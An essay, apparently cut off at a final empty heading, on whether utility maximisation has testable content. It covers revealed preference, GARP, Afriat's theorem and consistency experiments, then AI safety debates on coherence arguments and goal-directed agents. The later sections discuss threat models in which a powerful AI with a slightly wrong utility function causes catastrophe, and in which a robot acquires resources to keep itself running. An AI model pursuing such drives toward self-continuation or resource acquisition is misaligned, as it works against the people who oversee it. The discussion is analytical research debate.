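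In a reply to Tyler, Curt Welch argued that we can see any machine that maximises an expected value as two machines, one that calculates the value and one that picks actions to maximise it. We can divide the lamp machine this way, with steps 1 and 2 in the first half and step 3 in the second. But the first half already determines what the lamp will do. In step 1 it runs the original program and gets "on" before it uses the score for "on", so step 3 adds no information.

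The definition therefore needs to require that we can compute the machine's utilities without first knowing its choice. Suppose the drinks machine scores each drink by its sugar content minus its price. We can work out the score for cocoa from the recipe and the price list without knowing which drink the machine will choose. Once we have all the scores, we can infer the choice, as we should be able to with a utility function. With the lamp machine, however, we need to know the choice before we can work out the scores.

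This condition allows an option's utility to depend on the other options available. Sen's dinner guest may give the medium apple a high value when there is a larger one on the plate and a low value when there isn't. We can work out that value from which apples are on the plate, and perhaps something about manners, without knowing which apple he takes. The wrapped program, by contrast, has to compute which option the original program selects before it can give a value to any of them.

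The machine that looks up its scores in a stored table is a harder case. It appears to meet the condition, because when it runs it reads the scores without first working out A's choice. But whoever made the table had to run A on every history to fill it in. It would be odd if a program became a genuine utility maximiser just because someone had done the calculation in advance, so the condition should cover the whole process that produced the scores, including any part that took place before the machine was switched on.

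The lamp also shows that the condition can't be about the scores alone. Its rule is simple enough that we could describe the scores without mentioning the program. A history gets a 1 if the lamp is off at the start and is then on exactly when somebody is in the room. A designer who wanted to save electricity might write down that function before any program existed, and then look for actions that maximise it. Her scores would match the wrapped program's in every row of the table, but she would have got them from what she wanted the lamp to achieve. A long and arbitrary program may have no such description, and then the only way to find out which history gets the 1 is to run the program.

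## A shopper whose purchases are observed

Economists regularly assign utilities after the fact. They record what somebody bought and then look for a utility function that would have led to those purchases, much as the engineer gave a 1 to whatever the lamp program did. But they usually define the function over bundles of goods instead of whole histories, so they may find that no function fits.

A shopper buys only apples and pears. On Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys 1 apple and 2 pears. On Tuesday the prices have swapped, and she buys 2 apples and 1 pear.

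| | Cost of 1 apple and 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples and 1 pear | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (apples 1, pears 2) | 5 | 4 | 1 apple, 2 pears |
| Tuesday (apples 2, pears 1) | 4 | 5 | 2 apples, 1 pear |

On both days she spends 5 when the other bundle would have cost 4. On Monday she could have bought 2 apples and 1 pear and spent the change on a third apple. Since she didn't, 1 apple and 2 pears must have at least as high a utility as 3 apples and 1 pear. If more fruit is always better, 1 apple and 2 pears must also have a higher utility than 2 apples and 1 pear. On Tuesday she could have bought 1 apple and 2 pears and spent the change on a third pear, so by the same reasoning 2 apples and 1 pear must have the higher utility. No function on bundles can satisfy both conditions.

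This argument depends on the assumption that more fruit is better. Without it, an observer could give every bundle a utility of 0, and whatever the shopper bought would maximise her utility. Economists therefore look only for non-satiated functions, on which some slightly different bundle always has a higher utility.

### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced this kind of reasoning in 1938 because he wanted a theory of demand that relied only on prices and purchases. In his terms, a shopper who buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y reveals a preference for x over y. Our shopper breaks his weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who has revealed a preference for x over y must not then buy y when she could have afforded x.

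Comparing purchases two at a time can miss an inconsistency, though. Suppose another shopper buys a single piece of fruit on each of three days:

| Price of an apple, a pear, a plum | She buys | Cheaper fruit she passed over |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | an apple | a pear |
| 3, 2, 1 | a pear | a plum |
| 1, 3, 2 | a plum | an apple |

No two of these purchases conflict. For example, she passed over a pear to buy the apple, but when she bought the pear, she spent only 2 and an apple cost 3. Together, however, the three purchases form a cycle, with the apple above the pear, the pear above the plum and the plum above the apple.

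The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of any length. On occasion i, the shopper faces prices pⁱ and buys bundle xⁱ. At those prices, a bundle x would have cost pⁱ·x.

- She directly reveals a preference for xⁱ over xʲ if pⁱ·xⁱ ≥ pⁱ·xʲ, and a strict one if pⁱ·xⁱ > pⁱ·xʲ.
- She reveals a preference for xⁱ over xʲ if a chain of direct preferences leads from xⁱ to xʲ.
- GARP says that if she reveals a preference for xⁱ over xʲ, she must not directly reveal a strict preference for xʲ over xⁱ.

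Any shopper who maximises a non-satiated utility function satisfies GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some non-satiated utility function fits it. The function can also be chosen to be continuous, increasing and concave. Concavity roughly means that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either one. So a finite record of purchases conflicts with maximising such a function only if it contains a cycle that GARP forbids.

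For example, a man has 5 to spend each day at the same Monday and Tuesday prices. He buys 3 apples and 1 pear on Monday, and 1 apple and 3 pears on Tuesday. Each bundle costs 5 on the day he buys it and 7 on the other day, so he can't afford the other bundle on either day, and GARP holds. One utility function that fits his purchases gives a bundle of a apples and b pears the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. On Monday a bundle costs a + 2b, so nothing he can afford has a utility above 5, and the bundle he buys has a utility of exactly 5. The same is true on Tuesday, when a bundle costs 2a + b.

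Suppose that on Wednesday both fruits cost 1 and he has 4 to spend. If he spends it all, he can buy anything from 0 to 4 apples and spend the rest on pears. Buying 4 apples would mean passing over 3 apples and 1 pear, which also cost 4. But on Monday he paid 5 for 3 apples and 1 pear when 4 apples would have cost him only 4, so buying 4 apples on Wednesday would violate GARP. Buying 4 pears would violate it too. We can therefore predict that he will buy 1, 2 or 3 apples, even though we have never seen him face these prices.

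We got this prediction from two purchases and the assumption that one utility function on bundles fits all three days. By contrast, after we had seen the lamp go on once, assuming that it maximised an indicator function did not help us predict what it would do in an empty room.

Satisfying GARP is informative only if the shopper's budgets gave her chances to violate it. If prices never change and only her income does, she cannot violate GARP however erratically she buys, because a violation would require some bundle to cost more than itself.

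### Adding the date

An observer can defend the first shopper by letting her utility depend on the day. On Monday it could be the smaller of 2a and b, so that she wants two pears with every apple, and on Tuesday the smaller of a and 2b, so that she wants two apples with every pear. With 5 to spend, her best choice is then 1 apple and 2 pears on Monday and 2 apples and 1 pear on Tuesday, so the violation disappears.

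Once we count "2 apples and 1 pear on Monday" and "2 apples and 1 pear on Tuesday" as different outcomes, no purchase can conflict with any other, whatever she buys, just as with Maurice's finely divided holidays. For the same reason, we can't use her earlier purchases to predict what she'll buy on Wednesday.

But some changes of this kind are reasonable. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) describes a man who orders beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. An observer who ignores the weather would think he chooses differently from the same menu. If "stew in cold weather" and "stew in hot weather" count as different outcomes, a single ranking fits all these choices.

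Including either the weather or the date in the ranking removes the conflict. The ranking that includes the weather would be wrong if the man ordered salad on the next cold day, but no later order could contradict a ranking that includes the date, because each date occurs only once.

### How consistent are people?

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) tested 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel for consistency with GARP. Each made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts, x and y. At the end the computer picked one of the 25 rounds at random, then one of the two accounts with equal probability, and paid 25 euro cents for each point in it.

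The accounts correspond to the apples and pears. In each round the participant saw a straight line on a graph and clicked somewhere on it. If the line ran from 100 points in x to 50 points in y, she could choose either end or a mix such as 40 in x and 30 in y, and a point in y was twice as expensive as a point in x. The computer drew a new line at random each round, so the prices varied widely.

A person either satisfies GARP or violates it, and a single misclick could cause a violation. Choi and colleagues therefore measured how far each person was from satisfying it, using an index that Afriat proposed in 1972. The index depends on a number e between 0 and 1. A bundle counts as one she passed over only if it cost no more than e times what she spent, so the condition pⁱ·xⁱ ≥ pⁱ·xʲ becomes e × pⁱ·xⁱ ≥ pⁱ·xʲ. When e is 1, this is the ordinary test. As e falls, fewer bundles count as passed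 over, and the violations eventually disappear. The index is the largest e at which none remain.

Our first shopper scores 0.8. Each day she spent 5, when the bundle she bought on the other day would have cost 4. For any e above 0.8, the reduced budget of 5e is more than 4, so each purchase reveals a strict preference over the other, which is a violation. At e = 0.8 the reduced budget is exactly 4, so neither preference is strict and there is no violation.

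The average score in the Dutch experiment was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations. Choi and colleagues compare this with an earlier laboratory experiment on 93 students and staff at Berkeley, who averaged 0.954 over 50 choices. Among the Dutch participants, older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those on high incomes.

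Households also had 15 to 19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. The main estimate, from 517 households, is fairly imprecise, and a correlation can't establish that consistency made anyone richer. Still, it shows that differences in the score are related to people's lives outside the experiment.

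A person can score highly without choosing sensibly. Twenty-nine participants almost always put all their points in the same account. Someone who always puts everything in x maximises the function U(x, y) = x and scores a perfect 1. She will take 50 points in x when she could have had 100 in y, even though the two accounts are equally likely to pay out.

To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the scores. If a person cares only about the money and its probability, the names of the accounts shouldn't matter, so the mirror images should be consistent with the original choices. The average score fell to 0.733.

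We can read these results as scores for the same clicks on different domains:

| What counts as the same outcome | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same points in each account in the same round | 1, whatever people do |
| The same points in each account in any round | 0.881 |
| The same two amounts, whichever account each is in | 0.733 |

The top row applies the trick with dates to the experiment. It would give everyone a perfect score of 1, which could not be correlated with wealth or anything else. The participants came out as imperfect utility maximisers only because Choi and colleagues decided beforehand that the round didn't matter. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, and they have to make the same kind of decision.

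### Acting "as if"

Afriat's theorem applies however a shopper decides what to buy. Suppose a man always spends half his fruit money on apples and half on pears because his mother did. His purchases will never violate GARP, because someone who maximised the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears would buy exactly the same fruit. He is therefore a utility maximiser in the behavioural sense, even though he never calculates that product.

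The best-known defence of ignoring this difference is Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Friedman held that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. One of his examples is the hypothesis that leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as possible and knew the relevant physics. Leaves don't know physics, but the hypothesis correctly implies that they are generally denser on the south side of a tree, and less so if something shades that side. Similarly, Friedman argued that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, and that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns, partly because those that don't tend to go out of business.

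Friedman required an "as if" story to do more than fit the facts, though this defence is sometimes taken to license any story that fits. He wrote that economic theory "must be more than a structure of tautologies" if it is to predict anything. The leaf hypothesis meets this standard because we specify sunlight before looking at a particular tree. "Leaves maximise being where they are" also fits every tree, but we couldn't use it to predict where the leaves will be on a tree we haven't seen.

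Friedman also noted that infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of facts, and suggested choosing among them partly by simplicity. He considered a hypothesis simpler if we need to know less beforehand to make a prediction with it. An indicator function does as badly as possible on this measure, because we need to know everything the agent would do before we can write it down.

Friedman also saw some value in mechanism. Leaves may be denser in sunlight because sunlight helps them grow, and he preferred this explanation to the one about leaves seeking light because it belongs to a more general theory with more implications that could turn out false. The same applies to the man who copies his mother. If the shop begins to sell plums, a utility function on apples and pears gives us no prediction, but if we know about his habit, we can guess that he'll ignore the plums.

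Gul and Pesendorfer, who held that theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, could accept most of this. They argue that economists can ignore mechanism because they use utility functions to organise evidence about choices and make no claims about the brain, so facts about the brain cannot refute them. That is reasonable, but it makes testing the function against choices more important. If we set aside evidence about how the shopper decides, only her choices could conflict with the function, and if we also allow utility to vary with the date, her choices cannot conflict with it either.

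Amartya Sen made a different objection in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". He argued that if economists define a person's preferences by her choices, and her interests by her preferences, then anyone who chooses consistently will seem to be pursuing her own interests, whether she is an egoist or a saint. Sen illustrated the mistake with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, then complains when he takes the large apple. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. When the first says the small one, the second replies that the first has got what he wanted.

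The complaining boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, which Sen calls commitment, so his choice doesn't show that he is happier with it. This objection is compatible with everything Afriat proved. A function that fits a shopper's purchases may predict her next one very well without measuring how well off she is. "She maximises utility" is then a substantive claim about her behaviour, but it doesn't imply that she does whatever is best for her.

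### Can anyone refute "everybody maximises something"?

Boland (1992), in *The principles of economics*, restates an argument from a 1981 article about whether criticism of the maximisation hypothesis can succeed. He takes the hypothesis to be that every decision-maker maximises something. Nobody can verify this, because there will always be decision-makers we haven't examined, or refute it, because when one candidate for the "something" fails, there are always others to try.

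Boland denied that this makes the hypothesis a tautology. A tautology is true because of its logical form, whereas the hypothesis, he argued, could be false, since some people might maximise nothing. He thought no one could ever show that it was false.

Dasgupta and colleagues report that Bruce Caldwell, replying in 1983, agreed that the hypothesis is untestable but gave other reasons. One is that the hypothesis doesn't specify what people maximise, so we might as well claim that everybody maximises "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. Another is that if someone's purchases violate the axioms of revealed preference, a defender can say that her tastes or information changed between purchases.

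The point about glitch seems mistaken. We showed, without saying what the function measured, that no non-satiated function on bundles fits the first shopper's purchases, so calling it glitch would make no difference. Dasgupta and colleagues make the same reply. They define a maximiser as someone whose choices fit some complete ranking of the options, and a person's choices may fit no such ranking, whatever the ranking is about.

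Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, also rejected Boland's conclusion. Mongin read the hypothesis as the claim that for every consumer there is a continuous function V on bundles that represents their preferences. Suppose somebody strictly prefers A to B, and likes B at least as much as C and C at least as much as A. Then V would have to satisfy V(A) > V(B) ≥ V(C) ≥ V(A), which is impossible. A single cycle like this rules out every candidate for V, so we don't have to test the infinitely many candidates one by one.

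He explains what went wrong with an example from Herbert Simon. Two observations can refute the claim that there is a number k such that y = kx in every observation, even though there are infinitely many values of k to try. If y is 2 when x is 1, and 5 when x is 2, no single k fits both. But if we reorder the words to claim that in every observation there is a number k such that y = kx, we can set k to 2 for the first observation and 2.5 for the second, and keep choosing a new k for each later one.

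Letting the shopper's utility depend on the date also makes it impossible for her purchases to show that she isn't maximising utility. A different function can then be used for each day, and some function will always fit a single day's purchase. If the same function has to fit her purchases on every day, the claim that she maximises utility can be false, as her purchases on Monday and Tuesday showed.

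Mongin is therefore right about the hypothesis he tested, whose domain is bundles of goods. Boland's version leaves the "something" open, so a defender can always change the domain. Boland says he was describing how economists use the hypothesis and why they put it beyond question, and they do sometimes use it this way. Simon, for example, argued that people settle for an option that is good enough instead of maximising. If a shopper buys the first acceptable melon she finds, a defender can answer that she is maximising once we subtract the effort of looking for a better one.

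This may well be true of her, but Boland's own distinction between explaining and explaining away applies. An economist explains a choice by stating the objective in advance, at the risk of being wrong, and explains it away by assuming maximisation and inferring the objective from the choice. If we say beforehand how much effort the shopper would make to save a given amount, we can predict how many melons she will inspect when prices vary more from stall to stall, and then check. We can't test our explanation of her original choice if we infer how much effort she was willing to make from when she stopped looking.

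### When two outcomes count as the same

Dasgupta and colleagues rejected Boland's reasoning but accepted his conclusion. Their example, which resembles Sen's dinner guest, is a party guest who takes an apple from a tray of several apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange when the tray holds one apple and several oranges. His choices are inconsistent unless taking the only apple, and so being rude, counts as a different outcome from taking one of several apples.

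An observer who sees an apparent violation can't tell whether the guest is inconsistent or cares about some feature that the observer has left out. There are infinitely many such features, so she can never rule out that describing the options differently would make the guest's choices consistent. She is always testing two claims together, that the guest is consistent and that she has described the guest's options correctly.

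This is correct, but as Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge, philosophers of science have said the same about hypotheses in general. If a planet strays from its predicted orbit, astronomers can give up their theory of gravity or suppose that there is another planet they haven't seen. We don't call the theory empty for that reason, because the supposed planet would have other effects that astronomers can look for. Redescribing the guest's options is likewise acceptable if the new description has other consequences we can check. For example, if he avoids the last apple because he is afraid of seeming rude, we would expect him to take it when he is alone.

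Sen concluded in 1993 that there is no such thing as purely internal consistency of choice, because whether two choices conflict depends on what the chooser is trying to do. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from game theory. One player picks strategy a when his strategies are a, b and c, but b when they are a, b and d. No ranking of strategies fits both choices, but he is seeking the highest payoff both times. Replacing c with d changes what his opponent will do, so a no longer leads to the same outcome. His choices look inconsistent only if we take his preferences to be over strategies instead of outcomes.

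John Broome proposes that we distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This gives sensible answers in all these cases. It is rational to care about being rude, or about eating hot food in cold weather. It isn't rational to prefer pears merely because it is Monday, so the observer can't use the date to excuse the first shopper. If the pears were riper on Monday, the observer may count ripe and unripe pears as different outcomes, and can then test whether she buys more pears whenever they are ripe.

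An agent may care about things that it isn't rational to care about. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Broome's rule doesn't let us count the same pain on a Tuesday and on a Wednesday as different outcomes, so the man's preferences look inconsistent. Yet he is easy to predict once we know about this indifference. Broome's rule is useful for judging whether somebody is rational, but Philip Pettit's test, which is based on the agent's own desires, is better for predicting what an unfamiliar agent will do. The observer must still check her guess about those desires against new choices.

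James Dreier argued more generally, in his 1996 paper "Rational Preference", that telling someone to maximise expected utility adds nothing to telling them to satisfy the axioms. If your preferences break the axioms, there is no utility function whose expectation you could maximise, and if they satisfy the axioms, you are already maximising the expectation of one. If we may also divide outcomes as finely as we like, even the advice to satisfy the axioms rules nothing out.

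Dreier's argument applies to utilities that we construct from an agent's preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. An employer who tells a manager to maximise expected profit gives her real advice, because profit is defined in the accounts and she can fail to maximise it. Someone could define profit, or the drinks machine's score of sugar minus price, without knowing what the agent would choose. When nobody can define the quantity this way, an observer has to give her claim content by deciding which outcomes count as the same before she explains the choices.

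A domain announced in advance must also be coarse enough for the same outcome to be available in different choices, as the same bundle of fruit is at different prices. Dewey chose his domain before looking at any particular agent, but it consisted of complete histories, and no history available in an empty room is also available in an occupied one. An observer may still revise her domain when it fails. If she leaves out the weather and then sees the man switch from stew to salad, she can add it, but she has to test her new theory on later orders, because the ones that led her to revise the domain don't count as evidence for it.

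## A robot that only twitches

Preferences that fit no utility function can cost an agent money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent will pay a penny for any swap it sees as an improvement, and starts with an apple and nine pennies. A trader offers it three swaps:

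| The agent hands over | It gets | Pennies left |
|---|---|---|
| an apple and a penny | a quince | 8 |
| a quince and a penny | a pear | 7 |
| a pear and a penny | an apple | 6 |

The agent now has its apple back and is three pennies poorer. It will lose its other six pennies in two more rounds. It agreed to every swap, but it would rather have kept the apple and all nine pennies, so it is worse off by its own standards. An agent with a consistent ranking of the fruits would have refused at least one swap.

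Some writers on AI safety have used coherence arguments like this one to predict how advanced AI will behave. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with goals will want to be rational, and will therefore turn their goals into utility functions. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in several essays, including *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). A simple version of the argument has four steps:

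1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function will accept losses it could have avoided.
2. A machine much more capable than we are would correct such mistakes, or at least the ones we could notice, because if we could notice them, so could the machine.
3. We should therefore expect its choices to look to us like those of an expected utility maximiser.
4. Expected utility maximisers are dangerous, because a powerful one with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe.

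Yudkowsky's claim was more careful than this. He allowed, for example, that a machine might be powerful even if no one had optimised it enough to remove its inconsistencies.

### Shah's three agents

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted step 3 but denied that it leads to step 4. He gave three examples of agents that maximise expected utility without being dangerous in this way:

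- a robot that constantly twitches
- an agent that always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A"
- an agent with a policy that someone generated by picking a random action for every possible history

Each of them maximises its own indicator utility function, as Dewey's construction guarantees. But none is goal-directed, because none acts to bring about certain outcomes across a wide range of circumstances.

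These agents are also immune to the trader. If he offers the robot a quince, it twitches. If the options are "accept" and "decline", the agent that likes the letter "A" will accept all nine swaps and end up with no pennies. But its indicator function gives pennies no value, and accepting was the only way to get a utility of 1, so it has lost nothing by the standards of that function. Shah adds that these agents don't seem to have preferences in the ordinary sense, which makes it hard to say what exploiting them would mean.

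The agent with the random policy is deterministic, because someone used randomness only to write the policy. A robot that drew a new random number before each twitch would have no indicator function of its own, but it would still maximise a function that gives every history the same value.

Shah argues that these agents could in principle be intelligent, in reply to the objection that they are stupid and the argument is about very intelligent ones. The robot might contain a part that predicts the future accurately and works out how to change it, but whose output has no effect on the motors. He agrees that nobody would want to build such a robot. But this is a fact about the people who build machines, and we can't derive it from the axioms of decision theory.

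Another objection is that a twitching robot could be dangerous. If it broke down, it could no longer twitch, so it might try to acquire resources that would keep it running. Shah answered that this is true of a robot that tries to maximise its number of twitches, but not of one whose motors run on random numbers.

Suppose a robot can twitch once a second and its battery will last another 100 seconds. There is a charger 10 seconds' walk away, and the robot can't twitch while walking. If it stays where it is, it will twitch 100 times. If it walks to the charger, it can plug itself in and twitch 1,000 times or more. A robot that maximises its number of twitches will go to the charger. For Shah's robot, the indicator function assigns 1 to staying put and 0 to walking. Until the battery runs low, an observer might not be able to tell the two robots apart.

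Shah makes a similar point about step 4's claim that a slightly wrong utility function is dangerous. Suppose a utility function gives a 1 to good histories and a 0 to bad ones, and somebody accidentally gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst outcome of this slight error is that Shah stubs his toe. Mistakes are more dangerous in functions that reward some broad feature of the world, because a powerful agent could pursue that feature at the expense of everything the function leaves out.

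### What remains of the axioms

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow the twitching robot, even though they seem to rule out a lot. Shah explains this by supposing that the world is deterministic and that outcomes are whole histories. The continuity and independence axioms are conditions on preferences between gambles. If the agent knows exactly which history will follow from each action, it never faces a gamble, so its choices can't violate either axiom.

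That leaves completeness and transitivity. An observer who sees the agent bring about one history can rank that history first and tie all the others below it. This ranking is complete and transitive. The fruit agent also meets both conditions if we say that it most wanted a history in which it swaps an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, paying a penny each time.

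This is sometimes a reasonable thing to say. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. She ends up where she started with less money, but she hasn't been exploited, because she wanted to visit Paris and then come home.

Adding chance to the world doesn't help much because, as with the program that ordered drinks, no history is available in two different choices.

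Richard Ngo broadly sided with Shah in a 2019 essay. He found the obvious remedy, defining utility over states of the world at a particular time, unsatisfactory. One of his examples is a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley and back to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about which city she is in, but she may have wanted a round trip if she cares about histories.

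But some sensible goals concern histories. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. Nobody could tell from the state of the world in any one year whether you had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. A utility function on states can't represent this goal.

Ngo also pointed out that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since she is older and remembers the journey. Strictly speaking, then, her choices don't conflict even if her preferences are over states. We normally ignore such details, but the axioms don't specify which ones to ignore. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, which is at least openly a matter of judgement.

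This seems too pessimistic. The experiment with the Dutch participants produced useful scores because the researchers decided in advance that the round didn't matter, and we could make similar decisions about machines. One reply to Ngo proposed grouping histories that differ only in ways that no designer or other process that shapes agents is likely to select for. Nobody cares whether the robot twitches in one random sequence or another, so both sequences would count as the same outcome. This rules out the robot's indicator function, which assigns different numbers to the two sequences.

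This works only if we also assume that the agent isn't indifferent to nearly everything it could achieve, since a utility function that gives every outcome the same number would still fit the robot. With that assumption, the claim "this robot maximises utility" could be false, for example if the robot preferred to keep its battery full but went on twitching beside a charger.

Ngo answered that this reply relies on facts about what designers want, and that coherence arguments add little once we have those facts. They do add something, though. If we know that an agent cares about fruit and pennies, we can use a coherence argument to infer that circular preferences about fruit will cost it pennies, which we might not have noticed otherwise.

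### What Shah did not claim

Shah objected to the claim that any intelligent agent must be goal-directed, not to the separate claim that people are likely to build goal-directed agents. He did not argue that advanced AI will be safe, and in a later comment he wrote that he thinks people probably will build goal-directed agents. But he held that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives us no reason to expect this, because it describes how an agent with goals should reason.

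He also thought that an agent with a utility function written into it would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. The lamp machine is an exception, since its explicit utilities only recorded what the original program would do.

In the same discussion, Shah argued that it would be odd if the theorem alone implied that AI is dangerous. In a deterministic world, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. Anyone who thinks coherence alone makes a machine dangerous should therefore think that a machine in such a world is dangerous merely because it ranks outcomes consistently.

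### Pressure on agents that already have preferences

Grace accepts that any behaviour is logically consistent with maximising expected utility, but argues that coherence arguments could still make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Grace also points out that an agent may be incoherent even when some utility function fits its behaviour, because coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs.

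In Grace's example, a program called Assistant-Bot buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes. It then accepts a discount of $1 a week on the condition that the user goes only in the evenings. She now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes, when she could have had the ordinary membership for $5.

An observer could say that Assistant-Bot wanted this exact sequence of deals, or that it enjoys agreeing to things. But suppose it wants its user to have a gym membership, a better one if possible, and more money, and it weighs these wants differently in each comparison. Then it has a reason to change, because it is giving away money it would prefer its user to keep. Its designers and its user have the same reason to change it.

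Grace compares two parked cars to show that what happens inside an agent can matter even when its behaviour doesn't reveal it. The couple in the first car are happy to sit there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are parked for now, but we'd expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

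Grace expects that such changes will usually make an agent more goal-directed. Suppose a machine will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably settle on a rate such as twelve, and is unlikely to come to prefer one particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less, just as one driver gets further than two who keep swapping places at the wheel and heading for different towns.

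This is plausible, but it depends on the agent starting with preferences of the right kind. A machine that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent, so nothing inside it would push it to change. Grace notes that its owner might want to change it anyway. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the machine then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have done worse than they could have.

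How strong the pressure is also depends on the circumstances. AI Impacts, in a page that Grace wrote, lists conditions that something like an agent must meet before the prospect of losses leads it to reform itself. The fruit agent would have to:

- notice that its three preferences form a circle
- expect to meet traders often enough for the problem to be worth fixing
- see the missing pennies as a reason to change, instead of concluding that three good swaps must add up to a good result
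- be able to alter its own preferences

According to the page, the pressure towards coherence may often be too weak to matter. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, as Grace observes, yet their usual answers in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, still violate the independence axiom.

Shah largely agreed with this in his reply to Grace. He accepted that an agent with weak goals might come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. He objected to the earlier inference that an intelligent agent has any goals. An agent with no goals, such as the twitching robot, probably doesn't face the pressure Grace describes.

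Ngo made a more fundamental objection. He argued that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have the internal preferences that Grace relies on. Grace suggests in a footnote that something inside an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo replied that this again describes behaviour, so Shah's criticism still applies.

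Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. Health points are clearly related to real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Someone replied that a theory of health points could still be very useful to doctors deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, and compared this to the way economists use utilities. He was worried about people who use utilities to work out how to design a mind.

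Ngo is right that we don't have a good theory of what preferences are inside a machine. But Grace's suggestion has more content than an indicator function, because it requires an agent to favour the same outcomes in different circumstances. The twitching robot fails this test, since it doesn't favour anything except its own movements. The suggestion still lacks a way to decide which outcomes and circumstances to look at.

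### Choices that never arise, and outcomes far away

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thought Shah's post had given many readers the wrong impression. He considered it misleading to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility, because this is true only if we allow trivial outcomes and resources. He argued that coherence theorems have real content for ordinary systems, even the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in search of food. If we assume that the bacterium needs to gain sugar without wasting energy, we can predict that it won't regularly swim past plenty of sugar to reach a smaller amount further away. If it does, we learn either that we were wrong about what it needs or that natural selection hasn't removed the mistake.

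Shah replied that he agreed about particular systems, where it is often obvious which resources matter. He had been criticising an abstract argument that assumes nothing about the machine except that it is intelligent.

Wentworth also argued that indicator functions are less of a problem if we know what a system would do in situations that never arise, and Shah agreed that the description isn't vacuous in that case. That seems to concede too much. The lamp program showed that knowing more of an agent's policy doesn't help if every new situation comes with its own new outcomes.

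It would help to know how the agent would choose between the same outcomes in several situations. If outcomes are whole histories, this means asking which of two histories it would choose, then asking it to choose between each of those and a third. An agent could give circular answers, so the axioms would rule something out. Shah considers this method in his original post but doubts that we can apply it. We can't offer a machine a choice between two complete histories of the universe, so we'd have to say what it would choose if it could. If we can say this about any object, we can say it about a thermostat or a rock.

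Wentworth later changed his defence. He still accepted that we can describe anything as a utility maximiser, but said that for most systems, the utility functions that fit are mainly about details close to the system itself. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans has to steer parts of the world far away in space or time. Wentworth argued that such a system must behave roughly as if it maximised a utility function over those distant parts.

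Suppose a machine is meant to fill a warehouse in another city with apples by next year. It could spend its budget directly and deliver 100 apples, or make a circle of pointless trades first and deliver 90. If outcomes consist only of what is in the warehouse next year, we can't justify the trades by saying that the machine enjoyed them, because they aren't part of the outcome. By contrast, every sequence of the twitching robot's movements leaves the same number of apples in the warehouse, so the only utility functions certain to fit its behaviour on this domain assign the same utility to everything its twitches bring about.

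One critic answered that we could always pick some distant region and describe it so that whatever a system does to it counts as the system's target. For example, the robot's twitches warm the air slightly, and someone could call the resulting temperature its goal. This is the same trick as adding the date to the shopper's purchases, and we can prevent it the same way, by choosing the region and description in advance.

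The critic also thought there was a large gap between preferring more apples in the warehouse and doing everything possible to get them there. This objection is harder to answer. A machine that wants 100 apples and has no use for more could still be perfectly coherent. Requiring a utility function to be about distant things rules out the trivial ones but leaves many harmless ones.

### Where the agent's concern for outcomes comes from

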